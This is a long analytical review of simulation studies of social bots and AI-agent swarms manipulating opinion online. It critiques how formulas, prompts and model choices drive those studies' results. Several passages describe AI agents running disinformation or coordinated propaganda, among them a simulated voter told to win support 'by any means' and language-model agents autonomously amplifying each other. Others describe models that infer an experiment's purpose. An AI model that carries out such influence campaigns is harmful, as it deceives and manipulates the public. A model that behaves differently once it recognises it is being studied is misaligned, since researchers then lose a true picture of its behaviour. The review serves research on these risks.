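Lou and colleagues also compared amplification in their model with Twitter data. In both, human shares of low-credibility articles grew faster than bot shares. But in the simulation they show for this match, they set infiltration at 50%, far above the low level that produced equal popularity. Matching both patterns with one setting would have been more convincing.

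The model later became known as SimSoM. Truong, Lou and colleagues ran it on an empirical network instead of an artificial one in *Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics*, so one less part of the simulation was invented. The tactics they compared include infiltration and deception. In infiltration, fake accounts use believable interactions to get people in a target community to follow them, according to the research team's account in Kiowa County Press, *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*.

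### Why a weaker bot can persuade more people

Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found that bots with fewer contacts and fewer posts had more influence. They wanted to explain why bots' messages travelled widely even though the bots seemed to have few human contacts and little effect on them.

One simulation added a single bot to a model of cultural spread by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. In this version, 144 users sit on a ring, each connected to the 12 nearest others. Each user holds one of three possible positions on each of three topics. At each step, a randomly chosen user sends one belief to a neighbour, who adopts it with a probability equal to the share of topics on which the two already agree. This probability is 1/3 if they agree on one topic and zero if they agree on none. The bot follows the same rules, except that it never changes its beliefs.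 It starts with one belief that nobody else holds, so anyone who later holds that belief must have got it from the bot, directly or through others.

Suppose the bot's positions are X, 1 and 1, where X is the new belief. Ana, who is connected to the bot, holds 2, 1 and 3. Her friend Ben holds 2, 3 and 3. Ben shares no positions with the bot, so the bot couldn't persuade him even if they were connected.

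A very active bot soon gives Ana the belief X, then changes her third position from 3 to 1. She now holds X, 1 and 1, the same as the bot. She has nothing left in common with Ben, so she can't pass anything on to him.

A less active bot gives Ana only X before she next talks to Ben. She then holds X, 1 and 3, and still agrees with him on the third topic. If she sends him X, he adopts it with probability 1/3. If he does, he holds X, 3 and 3, and agrees with Ana on two topics. He can then pass X on to his own friends, and he now has something in common with the bot.

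Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of users connected to the bot and the share of all messages sent by the bot, testing ten values of each from 5% to 95%. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times, ending each run when every pair of neighbours agreed on everything or on nothing. The table shows their example of a bot that sends 15% of the messages. Its figures appear to be shares of the whole population, so they can probably be added together.

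| Users connected to the bot | Connected users who adopted the belief | Other users who adopted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 79% | 84% |
| 95% | 73% | 4% | 77% |

The weakly connected bot spread its belief slightly further, and almost entirely through people it had never contacted. More active bots also had less influence, even on their own contacts. When a bot had links to 95% of users, adoption among its direct contacts fell from 84% to 55% as its activity increased. Keijzer and Mäs suggest that people who adopt the belief may later drop it, and that friends who never adopted it can't remind them of it.

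In a straight-line fit across all the combinations, the final share falls by about 19 percentage points as connectedness rises from zero to 100%, and by about 23 points as activity does. A curved fit suggests that nearly all the loss from activity comes early, with a fall of about 21 points as the bot's activity rises from 5% to 50% of messages and of less than one point from 50% to 95%. A modeller who makes a bot as active as possible as a precaution may therefore underestimate the influence a less active bot could have.

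The strong bots still converted many users. Even at full connectedness and activity, the straight-line fit predicts that about half the population will end up with the bot's belief. The "weak" bots were also fairly active. The least active bot in the main experiment sent 5% of all messages, more than seven times as many as an average user. One account converting between half and nearly all of a population is not a realistic estimate of a bot's influence. In the model, only the users' other beliefs contradict the new belief, and no one can look up the facts.

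Keijzer and Mäs tested whether the effect depends on details of their set-up. It persisted when users sent messages to all their contacts at once, when the researchers randomly rewired anything from none to all of the links, when they replaced the ring with a grid, and when links ran in only one direction. In some of these checks, the bot was only about as active as an ordinary user. The effect of activity reversed in one case, with a more active bot doing slightly better when it was linked to the one-twelfth of users with the fewest connections.

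These checks make it unlikely that the result is specific to the ring. Keijzer and Mäs also point to similar findings in bounded-confidence models. These findings are useful support, but all these models assume that people stop listening to others who have become too different. Keijzer and Mäs still call the effect "a largely untested hypothesis".

In Lou and colleagues' model, by contrast, having more followers makes bots more harmful. This is probably mainly because users in the model choose posts to reshare by their appeal and never drift apart from their friends. The two models measure different outcomes, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they imply opposite choices about which bots to remove first. More runs of either model would not show which choice is right. Researchers would have to find out how readily people stop listening to a friend whose views have changed.

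### A bot that nobody follows

Lou and colleagues' model is set up so that a bot without human followers is harmless. *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulates a platform where such a bot can still have influence, because a recommendation system selects what people see.

The model contains 100 people, each with a private opinion between 0 and 1 and a noisier public version of it. The average opinion starts at about 0.4. The single bot always holds an opinion of 0.8 (another passage of the paper gives 0.7). The bot has no links to anyone, but the recommendation system can put its posts in people's feeds, so "no direct contact" means only that nobody follows it.

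In the simulation, people are more likely to engage with a post the further it is from their own opinion. Someone at 0.4 has a 40% chance of engaging with a post at 0.8 and a 10% chance of engaging with a post at 0.5. When they engage, they update their opinion by a Bayesian rule, under which agreement makes people more extreme and disagreement makes them less certain. The recommendation system shows posts at random for the first ten steps, then uses the record of who engaged with what to predict which posts each person will engage with.

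Pescetelli and colleagues ran the model 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, for 100 steps each, using the same random seeds for both. The bot shifted the average opinion by 5%. At any step, an average of only 2.5 people engaged with its posts, and their opinions changed by an average of 30%. Nearly everyone's opinion differed between the two versions, including people who might never have engaged with the bot. The paper reports these differences as 33 to 48 percentage points in one place and 2 to 48 in another. The wider range is easier to reconcile with an average shift of 5%.

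The fact that nearly everyone was affected is weak evidence that the bot pulled people towards its opinion. In a random process where people keep influencing each other, even a small disturbance can leave almost everyone with a different opinion than they would otherwise have had, without pushing them in any particular direction. The shift in the average is better evidence, because undirected changes would tend to cancel out. Pescetelli and colleagues also found that the bot had more effect the further its opinion was from the average, as one would expect if it was pulling people towards its opinion.

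They emphasise that the bot can distort what the recommendation system learns about people's tastes. But comparing runs with and without the bot doesn't isolate this effect, because the system also shows people the bot's posts. To isolate it, they could let the system learn from the bot's behaviour without showing anyone the bot's posts. If the average opinion still shifted, the distorted learning would be the cause.

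The result also depends on which posts people prefer. A bot with an unusual opinion has an advantage when people prefer posts they disagree with and the recommendation system learns to show them such posts. Pescetelli and colleagues also tried a version in which people prefer posts close to their own views, and they acknowledge that this choice may affect the main results. They describe their study as a proof of concept, which seems right. It shows how a recommendation system could give influence to an account with no followers, but the size of the shift, 5%, depends on their settings.

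### What each model would have missed

These models illustrate the complaint about omitted mechanisms. In Keijzer and Mäs's example, a simulation that measured belief change only among the 5% of users connected to the bot would have counted the 5% of the population who adopted the belief directly, but not the 79% who got it through others. A simulation that gave the bot no followers and left out recommendations would have shown no influence, because it would have excluded the route that Pescetelli and colleagues later simulated.

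Ross and colleagues found that a few bots could tip a whole network, but their network had no separate communities, which may also have helped produce this result. When Cabrera and colleagues added communities, losing opinions survived more easily. Their simulations had no bots, so they do not refute the earlier result, but communities could weaken the effect that Ross and colleagues found.

These positive results isolate mechanisms that researchers can look for, as Trivers's model of cleaner fish did. If Keijzer and Mäs are right, people who adopt a bot's message slowly should pass it on more than people who adopt it quickly. But the simulation doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers didn't measure how many real networks resemble the ring or how many people behave like Ana and Ben. Likewise, Ross and colleagues found that a 2–4% share of bots was enough under certain conditions,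 but they didn't estimate how often those conditions occur.

### From bots to AI systems

None of these results is specifically about AI. The manipulators in these simulations all have fixed opinions, and Lou and colleagues write that it makes no difference to their analysis whether software or people control the fake accounts. Pescetelli and colleagues think their findings could also apply to human trolls and partisan accounts. Keijzer and Mäs note that the bot could even represent reality, as a source of signals about the truth for scientists, who might learn so fast that they leave everyone else behind.

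Researchers still use such models as evidence about AI. Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), by a researcher who simulated swarms of fake accounts with a social media model, reports that infiltration was by far the most effective tactic. It warns that AI swarms could use infiltration to create an illusion of broad agreement. This argument holds only if AI systems are better than older bots at getting people to follow them. That is plausible, since they can hold a conversation, but the level of infiltration is an input to the simulation, so the simulation can't show how an account achieves it. If Lou and colleagues are right about the threshold, more appealing posts would add little once the bots have enough followers, so an AI system's skill at winning followers might matter more than its skill at writing posts.

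In all these models, a post is a number or a label, so a bot can't tailor an argument to its reader or answer an objection. It also can't learn from failure, whereas an AI system in Ana's network might notice that she was losing touch with Ben and post less often, or begin with a topic on which Ben already agreed with it. AI agents may also work together without detailed instructions. In simulations described in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026), agents run by language models amplified each other's posts once they knew who their teammates were. A null result with fixed bots is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that can change its tactics. Positive results don't automatically carry over either, because the simulated people are as limited as the bots and can't become suspicious of an account that argues too well or ask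 who is behind it.

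## Simulations populated by language models

When language models play the people in a simulation, campaign accounts write actual messages, and the simulated public reads and answers them. Researchers also have more ways to determine the outcome in advance, through the formula that updates beliefs, the instructions that describe each character or the choice of model. Results so far are mixed, with influence spreading readily in some of these populations and false posts attracting almost no one in others.

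### How much of IO Factory's result comes from its formula

The campaigns in *IO Factory* shifted average beliefs by about 0.13 points on two topics and by 0.336 on a third. A language model writes and rates the posts, but the update formula, with its seven multiplied factors, does the persuading. Olejnik and colleagues do not list the values they gave these factors, so the numbers in the following example are invented. A civilian whose trust in public institutions stands at 6 comes across a post that calls the courts corrupt. The judge model rates the post's persuasiveness (p) at 0.6 and its own confidence (γ) at 0.9. The civilian's trust in the account (τ) is 0.5, her readiness to update (u) is 0.8, and the post is new to her, so r is 1. This belief changes at a rate (λ) of 0.1, and the post pushes trust down, so d is −1. Her score moves by

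0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.9 = −0.0216

and ends at about 5.98.

If she sees the same post again, r shrinks. It equals ρⁿ, where n is the number of earlier sightings and ρ is a decay factor, down to a chosen minimum. With ρ at 0.5 and a minimum of 0.1, ten sightings of this post would lower her trust by 0.053 points. Ten different posts with the same ratings would lower it by 0.216 points, four times as much, because r shrinks only for an identical post. An AI swarm can reword one message many times, and under this formula each new version has its full effect, though real readers may tire of an argument however it is phrased.

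The formula also has no term for forgetting, so a shift in belief stays until a post in the other direction reverses it. If a civilian moves 0.02 points at each of 50 exposures, she ends up a full point from where she started. If a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between exposures, the shift would level off at 0.2 points, and she would drift back to her old view once the campaign ended.

The simulation includes only a weak form of resistance. A civilian with little trust in the source or a low readiness to update moves less, but the direction depends on the post, not the reader. As long as none of the weights is negative, even a reader who despises the message moves slightly towards it, so a post can't backfire. Civilians can reply with their own posts, which go through the same formula, but nobody organises them. Olejnik and colleagues leave counter-campaigns, moderation and inoculation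 (preparing people in advance to resist manipulation) to future work.

The direction of the result is therefore almost guaranteed once the operators' posts reach civilians who trust them at all. The researchers tested each shift by calculating how often randomly flipping the signs of the 13 paired differences would produce an average as large. All three p-values are below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests, which is possible only if the campaign pushed beliefs the same way in all or nearly all of the pairs. This consistency would be expected from a rule under which every relevant post pulls beliefs in its own direction.

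The size of the shift depends just as directly on the settings. Doubling λ would roughly double every shift if the posts and their ratings stayed the same. Nobody has calibrated λ against real people, so 0.336 points can't be converted into a share of voters or a number of readers persuaded.

The results depended on the formula, but also on whether the operators' posts got into people's feeds and whether the judge rated them relevant. About half the civilians had some recorded interaction involving an operator. In the runs about Russia and eating insects, each civilian had about 50 measured exposures per topic, and roughly a third of those exposures changed the belief in question. In the run about public institutions, each civilian had about 60 exposures, and 90% of those changed the belief.

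That difference probably explains much of the gap between 0.13 and 0.336. Almost any political post bears on public institutions, while few bear on eating insects, so the gap does not show that real people give up their trust in institutions more easily than their distaste for insects. Olejnik and colleagues interpret the two designs separately because the designs differ in content, in target direction and in how many beliefs the campaign tried to change at once.

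It is also unclear how far the influence spread between civilians. Civilians passed on few posts, especially in the institutions run. By the end of that run, 43% of the measured posts that civilians wrote were about public institutions, so the campaign may have set the topic of conversation. But the researchers did not measure this share in the runs without a campaign, so it is unknown how much of the talk the operators caused.

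The campaign spread civilians' beliefs further apart as well as lowering them on average. It raised the study's measure of dispersion by 22% compared with the baseline in the institutions run, and by 5% in the other design. These runs therefore give more reason to worry about polarisation than the headline averages suggest.

Olejnik and colleagues make no claim about real-world persuasion, and they ask for calibration, sensitivity tests and comparison with real observations before anyone else makes one. They used a single model, Gemma 4 31B, for the reported runs, so the same model seems to have written and judged the posts, and its judgments may be biased toward its own writing.

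*IO Factory* looks more like Simulator A from the earlier example, where influence spreads almost regardless of the facts, than like Simulator B. If so, a failed campaign there would be more informative than a successful one. A failure would mean that the posts did not reach people, or that the civilians' own conversation cancelled them out, even under a rule that favours persuasion.

### What a rival persuader changes

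*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) uses language-model agents instead of an update formula. The researchers placed the agents in five networks of 18 to 42 members, with links copied from real Twitter accounts. They assigned one agent to promote a policy, such as a carbon tax or mandatory voting. After each of ten rounds, they asked every other agent how much it agreed with the policy, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each option has a value between 0 and 1, and an agent's score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each option. For example, an agent split evenly between "neutral" (0.5) and "lean to agree" (0.67) scores 0.58.

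The study comprised 4,400 runs. It used four models, 55 policy statements and two random seeds, and tested every combination both with a persuader alone and with a rival who argued the opposite.

With a single persuader, average beliefs generally moved towards the persuader and away from the model's prior. The prior is the answer the model gives to the same question with no character to play and no posts to read. In the four sparser networks, 69% to 83% of agents, depending on the model, moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader. When a rival was present, that share fell to between 37% and 55%, and average beliefs ended much closer to the prior. Among agents played by GPT-4o, the share that finished on the opposing side rose from 4.5% to 25.5%.

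Someone who ran only the single-persuader version would have concluded that one determined agent can persuade most of a small network. Opponents restrain influence, so leaving them out of that version weakens its positive result. The same doubt applies to *IO Factory*, whose operators faced no organised opposition.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation by Li and colleagues in which public accuracy scores and the blocking of particular influencers both reduced misinformation, while encouraging comments did not significantly reduce it. A simulation without accuracy scores or blocking would overstate how far false posts travel on a platform that has them.

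The two versions of the persuasion experiment differed in the agents' starting opinions as well as in whether there was a rival persuader. The researchers based each agent's starting opinion on its position in the network. With one persuader, these opinions ranged from "neutral" to "strongly agree", so no agent started out as an opponent. With two persuaders, they ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers used different ranges because an agent far from the only persuader need not be hostile to its message. But the starting opinions may account for some of the difference in outcomes. A cleaner test would use the same starting opinions in both versions and add only the rival.

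The starting opinions may also explain the study's most surprising result, that the single persuader moved only 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network, far fewer than in the sparser ones. Nearly all agents in the densest network were close to the persuader and therefore started at "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", which left them little room to move further. The researchers suggest instead that conversation among the other agents drowned out the persuader.

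A more serious doubt is whether the persuader's posts caused the movement. If they did, agents who saw more of them in a round should have moved more in that round. With two persuaders, each extra post from one side went with a small shift towards that side in all four models. With a single persuader, the association was close to zero and its sign varied between models. A few posts may have been enough, or every agent may have seen about the same number. Some of the movement may also have come from the set-up and would have occurred without a persuader. Olejnik and colleagues use runs without a persuader to subtract such drift, but this study has none.

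The persuader failed on some topics even when unopposed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 lean from the start against some statements about customs and family, such as that children should always defer to their parents. On those topics, the average belief of agents played by these models stayed below neutral with or without a rival. The study's results were otherwise largely positive, and it had ample power to detect movement, since the same agents moved readily on other topics. The null result shows where these models hold firm, but people hold firm on other things, and a population with different priors would presumably settle on different beliefs.

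With a rival persuader in the network, about 58% of GPT-4o agents started neutral and then swung back and forth, three times the share with a single persuader. If the harm in question is a public that can't settle on an opinion, adding a rival might make it worse.

The study also shows how the choice of measurement can create a null result. Only 0.18% of the agents' messages reversed a position outright and 12.4% softened one, although their answers to the seven-option question showed large shifts. Measuring influence only by what the agents wrote would have missed most of it.

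### False posts that found few takers

In *MOSAIC*, Liu, Le and colleagues (2025) built a simulated social network and fed it news. Nine in ten posts came from mainstream outlets, and one in ten repeated a false story that journalists at the rating company NewsGuard had identified. The population began with 50 agents and gained up to two more at each of 40 steps. Agents could like, share, comment on or ignore what they saw.

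True posts drew more reactions than false ones, even after accounting for there being nine times as many of them. Without fact-checking, agents played by GPT-4o reacted 346 times to the 450 true posts and 12 times to the 50 false ones, or about 0.8 reactions per true post and 0.2 per false post. With DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, true posts also drew three to five times as many reactions per post as false ones.

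Liu and colleagues point out that this contradicts findings about people. Vosoughi and colleagues followed stories on Twitter and found that false ones travelled faster and further than true ones. The comparison is an accidental positive control, a test of whether a method can detect a known effect, and *MOSAIC* failed it. Because its agents don't reproduce the pattern seen in real users, their indifference to false posts is weak evidence that real users would be indifferent too.

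The small number of shares may partly explain why false posts showed no advantage, but it is not the full explanation. GPT-4o agents shared true posts 84 times. If they had shared false posts twice as readily, the 50 false posts would have collected about 19 shares, but they collected 2. The same calculation for Claude gives about 12 expected shares, against 2 observed. These two runs were large enough to reveal a strong advantage for false posts. For DeepSeek, a doubled rate would have meant only 3 shares, so its total of zero is weak evidence. The shares also came from single runs in which agents could see each other's reactions, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of shares.

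The true and false stories were also chosen differently, which weakens the comparison. The true articles were popular ones from early 2025, and the researchers favoured non-political news when selecting them. The false stories were claims from December 2024 or earlier that NewsGuard had already tracked. Agents may have preferred the true posts because of their subjects, or recognised some of the false ones from their training data. Researchers could separate the effect of truth from that of topic by writing a true and a false version of the same story and showing each to half the agents.

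The design also could not detect the kind of influence that a swarm is supposed to have. It recorded reactions rather than beliefs, and the false articles entered the feed as ordinary news, with no coordinated accounts promoting them. The null result therefore applies only to falsehoods that spread without a coordinated campaign.

### A manipulator in a town of 20 or 100

In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) included a manipulator in a simulated mayoral election in the fictional town of Storhampton. Bradley campaigned on the environment and social programmes, and Bill on jobs and tax breaks. GPT-4o-mini played all the voters, who used a copy of the social media platform Mastodon for one simulated day and answered a poll every half hour. In one condition, the researchers instructed a voter called Glenn to win support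 for Bill by any means, including disinformation.

In a town of 20, Bradley's early lead seemed to vanish within five polls after Glenn arrived, but in a town of 100, Glenn made little difference. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest a dilution effect, in which the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population to have the same impact.

This is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have shown otherwise. Suppose Glenn can win over three people in a day. That is 15% of the vote in a town of 20 but only 3% in a town of 100. The researchers ran each condition once at each size. If the voters decided independently, chance alone would typically produce a gap between two runs of about 7 percentage points with 100 voters and about 16 points with 20. Three converts would be undetectable in the larger town and hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller one, so both the apparent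 effect among 20 voters and its absence among 100 are uncertain.

The control run makes matters worse, because Bradley's lead disappeared there too, without any manipulator. At most, Glenn made it disappear sooner.

In another condition, the researchers told every voter to care only about having a stable job and not about the environment, and Bill led from the start. The polls can therefore detect a large change in everyone's instructions, but that is a far stronger influence than one talkative neighbour can have. A useful control for Glenn would be a manipulator of known strength, such as one who reliably converts ten voters, tested enough times to establish how often the polls detect the effect.

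Glenn also ran on GPT-4o-mini, the same small model as his neighbours, so his failure in 2024 is weak evidence of what a more capable system could do in the same town.

### Does safety training make the public too sensible?

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for their agents' restraint. The agents may skip claims in which the model has low confidence. Companies also train commercial models to be helpful and safe, which may make the agents less likely to circulate doubtful or harmful content. If these explanations are right, every agent in such a simulation would be more careful about what it shares than a typical person.

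If this explanation is right, null results from such populations lose much of their value. The simulator would often miss influence that spreads among ordinary people, because that influence would stall among its more careful simulated people. But Liu and colleagues did not test the explanation. They could have done so by filling the same network with a version of the model from before its safety training.

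In their own data, the restraint appears to depend heavily on the situation. In another condition, an external language model fact-checked some posts and removed those it confidently judged false. The table gives the average number of likes, shares and comments per post, calculated from the totals Liu and colleagues report.

| Model playing the users | Fact-checking | Reactions per true post | Reactions per false post |
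|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | external | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | external | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | external | 40.7 | 9.7 |

Fact-checking increased engagement with true news, as Liu and colleagues stress. But with the external checker, false posts also drew more reactions, about 35 times as many for GPT-4o. Some of these reactions were comments and may have been corrections, but shares of false posts also rose, from 2 to 31. GPT-4o had the same safety training in both conditions. Without the checker, it rarely reacted to false posts largely because it rarely reacted to any posts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to agents' tendency to disengage when unsure.

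In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) observed very different behaviour in GPT-4o. They arranged agents in chains of 30. Each agent rewrote a news article in character, for instance as a young parent or a religious leader, and passed it to the next. An auditor then counted how many of ten factual questions about the original article a reader of the rewritten version could no longer answer correctly.

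When the same character did all 30 rewrites in a chain, the average loss over those rewrites exceeded three answers in 66 of the 210 combinations of character and article, a level Maurya and colleagues call "propaganda". In another 97, it was between one and three answers, which they call a "lie". Chains of young parents lost the most, 5.5 answers on average, while journalists and medical experts preserved most of the facts.

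These labels are too strong. An agent playing a young parent who drops a date and a place name from a crime report has left out two facts without telling a lie. The experiment also measures what survives in a text, and no agent in it believes or disbelieves anything. Most importantly, Maurya and colleagues made the agents pass the article on, so they could only observe how much it was distorted. In *MOSAIC*, agents could scroll past, and they nearly always did. The same model can stop a story in one design but not in the other, which is probably a large part of why one looks safe and the other alarming.

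Safety training also seems unlikely to protect all beliefs equally. GPT-4o agents ignored false news in *MOSAIC* but readily changed their views on policy questions in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*. This makes sense if the training discourages false or harmful claims, since an argument for a carbon tax is neither. A null result for false news would then be weak evidence about campaigns that rely on opinion, selective emphasis or apparent consensus, as the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe often do.

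*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which language-model agents adopted errors from one another and passed them on, and in which false testimony persisted among honest agents after the deceiver had left. The outcome depended partly on the group's make-up and how it reached decisions. These findings count against the idea that language-model populations are inherently resistant to false claims.

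*LLMs are Introvert* (2025) instead attributes the gap between simulated and real users to training that lacks the personal emotional processing behind human communication. Simulated users without anger or delight might share little, whether true or false, which would fit the low engagement in *MOSAIC* at least as well as safety training does. Deciding between the two explanations requires data on what makes real people believe and share false claims, and *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) notes that few simulation studies have checked whether the same factors are related to belief and sharing in their agents.

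### Outcomes written into the instructions

A sentence in a prompt can determine a simulation's result as firmly as a formula can, though a formula is easier to inspect. If researchers tell the agents to show confirmation bias and the agents then hold on to fake news that fits their views, the run mainly shows that the model follows instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cites a study of this kind. In its latest version, from September 2026, the researchers examined 576 language-model simulations and judged that 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance.

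Among the fields most relevant here, studies of persuasion and debate did worst on this test. Only 5.9% of those that could be scored passed, compared with 35% for studies of how information and misinformation spread and 53% for studies of opinion dynamics.

The first figure is imprecise because there are few persuasion studies, and some of the failures may be less damaging than they sound. The same researchers accept that a study of how selfish people behave may tell its agents to be selfish. By the same reasoning, a study of manipulation has to tell its manipulator to manipulate. The problem arises when the audience is instructed too. A simulation can tell Glenn to campaign for Bill and still test whether the other voters listen to him, but not if it also tells those voters that they are easily swayed.

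The researchers also repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions, with more varied characters, persistent memory and neutral prompts. The reported effects often disappeared or reversed. One of these effects was the decay of a message as agents pass it along a chain, which is closely related to what Maurya and colleagues measured. Earlier designs had told each agent to paraphrase what it received, without giving it a memory in which to process the message first.

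Even with neutral wording, a model may infer the purpose of an experiment. When asked to infer the purpose of the studies from their instructions, six recent models were right in 65% of cases. Recognising the purpose could bias the results in either direction. An agent that recognises a misinformation study might ignore every false post, which favours a null result, or reproduce the pattern it has learned from textbooks, which favours a positive one.

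In the researchers' pilot review, which covered 39 papers and used older models, the success rate was 51%. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two sets of studies differ, but they suggest that more capable models see through experiments more often. Replacing the GPT-4o agents in *MOSAIC* with a current model might therefore make their behaviour less lifelike while making their conversation more lifelike.

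## Tests of simulated people against real people

Several studies have compared simulated people with real ones and found errors in both directions, so the same simulated population can lead researchers to overestimate one harm and underestimate another.

### The same comments, read by a person and by a model

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared simulated people with real people one to one. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom to rate their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For each topic, participants then read three Reddit comments, rated their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after opinions.

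Each of six language models then simulated every participant. For each topic, the model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting opinion, along with the same three comments. It had to predict the person's new opinion and ranking.

Five of the six models showed no detectable average bias in either direction. The test was sensitive enough to detect a gap of only 0.12 points for the sixth, Llama 3.3. But a model can match the human average and still make large errors about individuals. GPT-5-Mini's average was within about 0.01 points of the human one, yet its guesses for individuals were off by an average of 0.82 points, the second-worst result. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64. A poll of the simulated population could therefore look right even if the simulation had changed the wrong people's minds. This matters in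 a network because a persuaded person with many followers can pass a belief on to more people than one with few.

The models were particularly poor at predicting which comments would persuade people. Pohl and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the comments with the ranking given by the person it was playing, using a score of 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The average scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, about what random ordering would produce. Each model also tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was playing, even though the real people disagreed with one another.

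An audience with such uniform tastes probably distorts simulated campaigns in two ways. A message that convinces one simulated person will tend to convince the rest, so the simulation exaggerates what a campaign can achieve with a single well-chosen post. It would also understate what an AI system could gain by tailoring its argument to each reader, if real people find different arguments convincing.

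The wording of the question could also make an effect nearly disappear in the simulation. Half the participants rated the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and half rated its opposite. After reading the comments, real people's support for a basic income fell by 0.43 points with the first wording and 0.36 with the second. Gemini's simulated people moved by 0.54 points with the first wording but only 0.05 with the second. A researcher who simulated only the second wording would have found almost no effect, even though real people changed their minds.

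The Reddit comments are public, so the models may have seen them in training, along with other users' reactions. Pohl and colleagues point out that this would make the models look more human than they are. The study also covers only one sitting and three topics, which the researchers chose partly because people's identities don't depend on them. It doesn't show how well models imitate people who have heard the same argument for months, or who are arguing about their religion.

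### Many small shifts or a few large ones

The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but usually by less. They also placed too many people in the neutral middle and mostly too few at the extremes.

As an invented example of how this affects a simulated campaign, suppose that 1,000 people read its posts. Among real readers, 200 move by two points and 800 don't move at all. Among simulated readers, 400 move by one point and 600 don't move. The average shift is 0.4 points in both groups, but the simulation doubles the number of people influenced. It also misses all 200 two-point shifts, which are the size needed to go from "disagree" to "agree".

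Such a simulation will tend to overstate the risk of a slight loss of confidence across a whole population, and to understate the risk that a few hundred people become convinced enough to threaten election officials. Measuring only the average would reveal neither error.

The same pattern may help explain why studies often find that language models exaggerate the effects of experiments on people. Researchers commonly express an effect as the average change divided by the spread between individuals. In the example, that gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, for real readers and 0.4/0.49, or about 0.8, for simulated ones, which is larger only because the simulated readers vary less.

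Language models also seem to change their stance easily when they aren't playing human characters. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed opinions with a chatbot while a control group only read statements. The chatbot changed people's opinions by 0.122 points more than the statements did, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the chatbot itself moved clearly towards the opposite stance. The estimate for people is imprecise, and the data would also fit an effect of almost half a point. If models change their stance as easily when they play people in a simulation, the simulated people will be too easy to persuade.

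### How errors build up over rounds

Pohl and colleagues tested a single change of opinion, but most simulations run many rounds, each starting from the opinions the last one produced. The models' results depended heavily on the starting opinion. When the models predicted participants' starting opinions from demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic, all six got the distribution wrong. When they updated those predicted opinions, the final opinions from all six also differed systematically from people's.

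Pohl and colleagues conclude that even a simulation that begins with real survey answers may reach conditions in which models no longer imitate people well, which they call simulation drift. They infer this from one step and didn't follow people and models through several rounds, but simple arithmetic shows why drift could matter.

Suppose that in each round of discussion, 90% of real people keep their opinion, compared with 80% of simulated people. After ten rounds, 35% of the real people would never have changed their opinion (0.9¹⁰), compared with 11% of the simulated people (0.8¹⁰). A modest excess of small changes in each round would therefore make the simulation greatly overstate how many people the discussion affected.

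If simulated people also lose a tenth of their distance from neutral in each round, someone who starts at 2 will be at 0.7 after ten rounds. In a population that begins with high trust in the courts, this drift alone will look like a successful campaign against the courts. *IO Factory* subtracts the results of a run without the campaign, which removes this error but doesn't restore the part of the campaign's effect that the drift has erased. If the campaign moved people by 0.5 points in the first round, only 0.17 points of that difference would remain ten rounds later.

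*DEBATE* (2025) compares discussions among four people with discussions among four simulated people. In 20 groups rated by human annotators, disagreement in private opinions fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among agents played by Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, so the size of the gap may be different with current models.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) had groups of five agents talk for 20 rounds, then fitted a formula in which each opinion is a mixture of the group's views and the agent's own starting view. Averaged over the agents, the group's share was over 80% for every type of model, which left under 20% for the starting view. The study had no human groups for comparison, so this doesn't prove that the agents were more open to influence than people are.

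Simulations whose agents agree too readily will exaggerate how fast a popular belief takes over and understate the risk that a society splits into hostile camps. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites work by Chuang and colleagues in which networked agents fragmented only when the prompt gave them confirmation bias. The paper itself finds that in some model families, confidence in the correct answer can move outside the range of the group's starting opinions, as if something other than the discussion were influencing it. If agents drift towards the truth in this way, a simulated campaign of false claims would be more likely to show no effect.

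### Believing a claim and passing it on

Simulated people seem to link believing a false claim with sharing it more closely than real people do. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara used three surveys of whether people believed certain false claims and would share them. The surveys covered 486 Americans on health claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, 377 Americans on three climate memes, and 708 South Koreans on political claims about the pandemic. The researchers gave language models each respondent's demographics, attitudes and media habits, along with information about the people the respondent talks to, and had the models answer the same questions.

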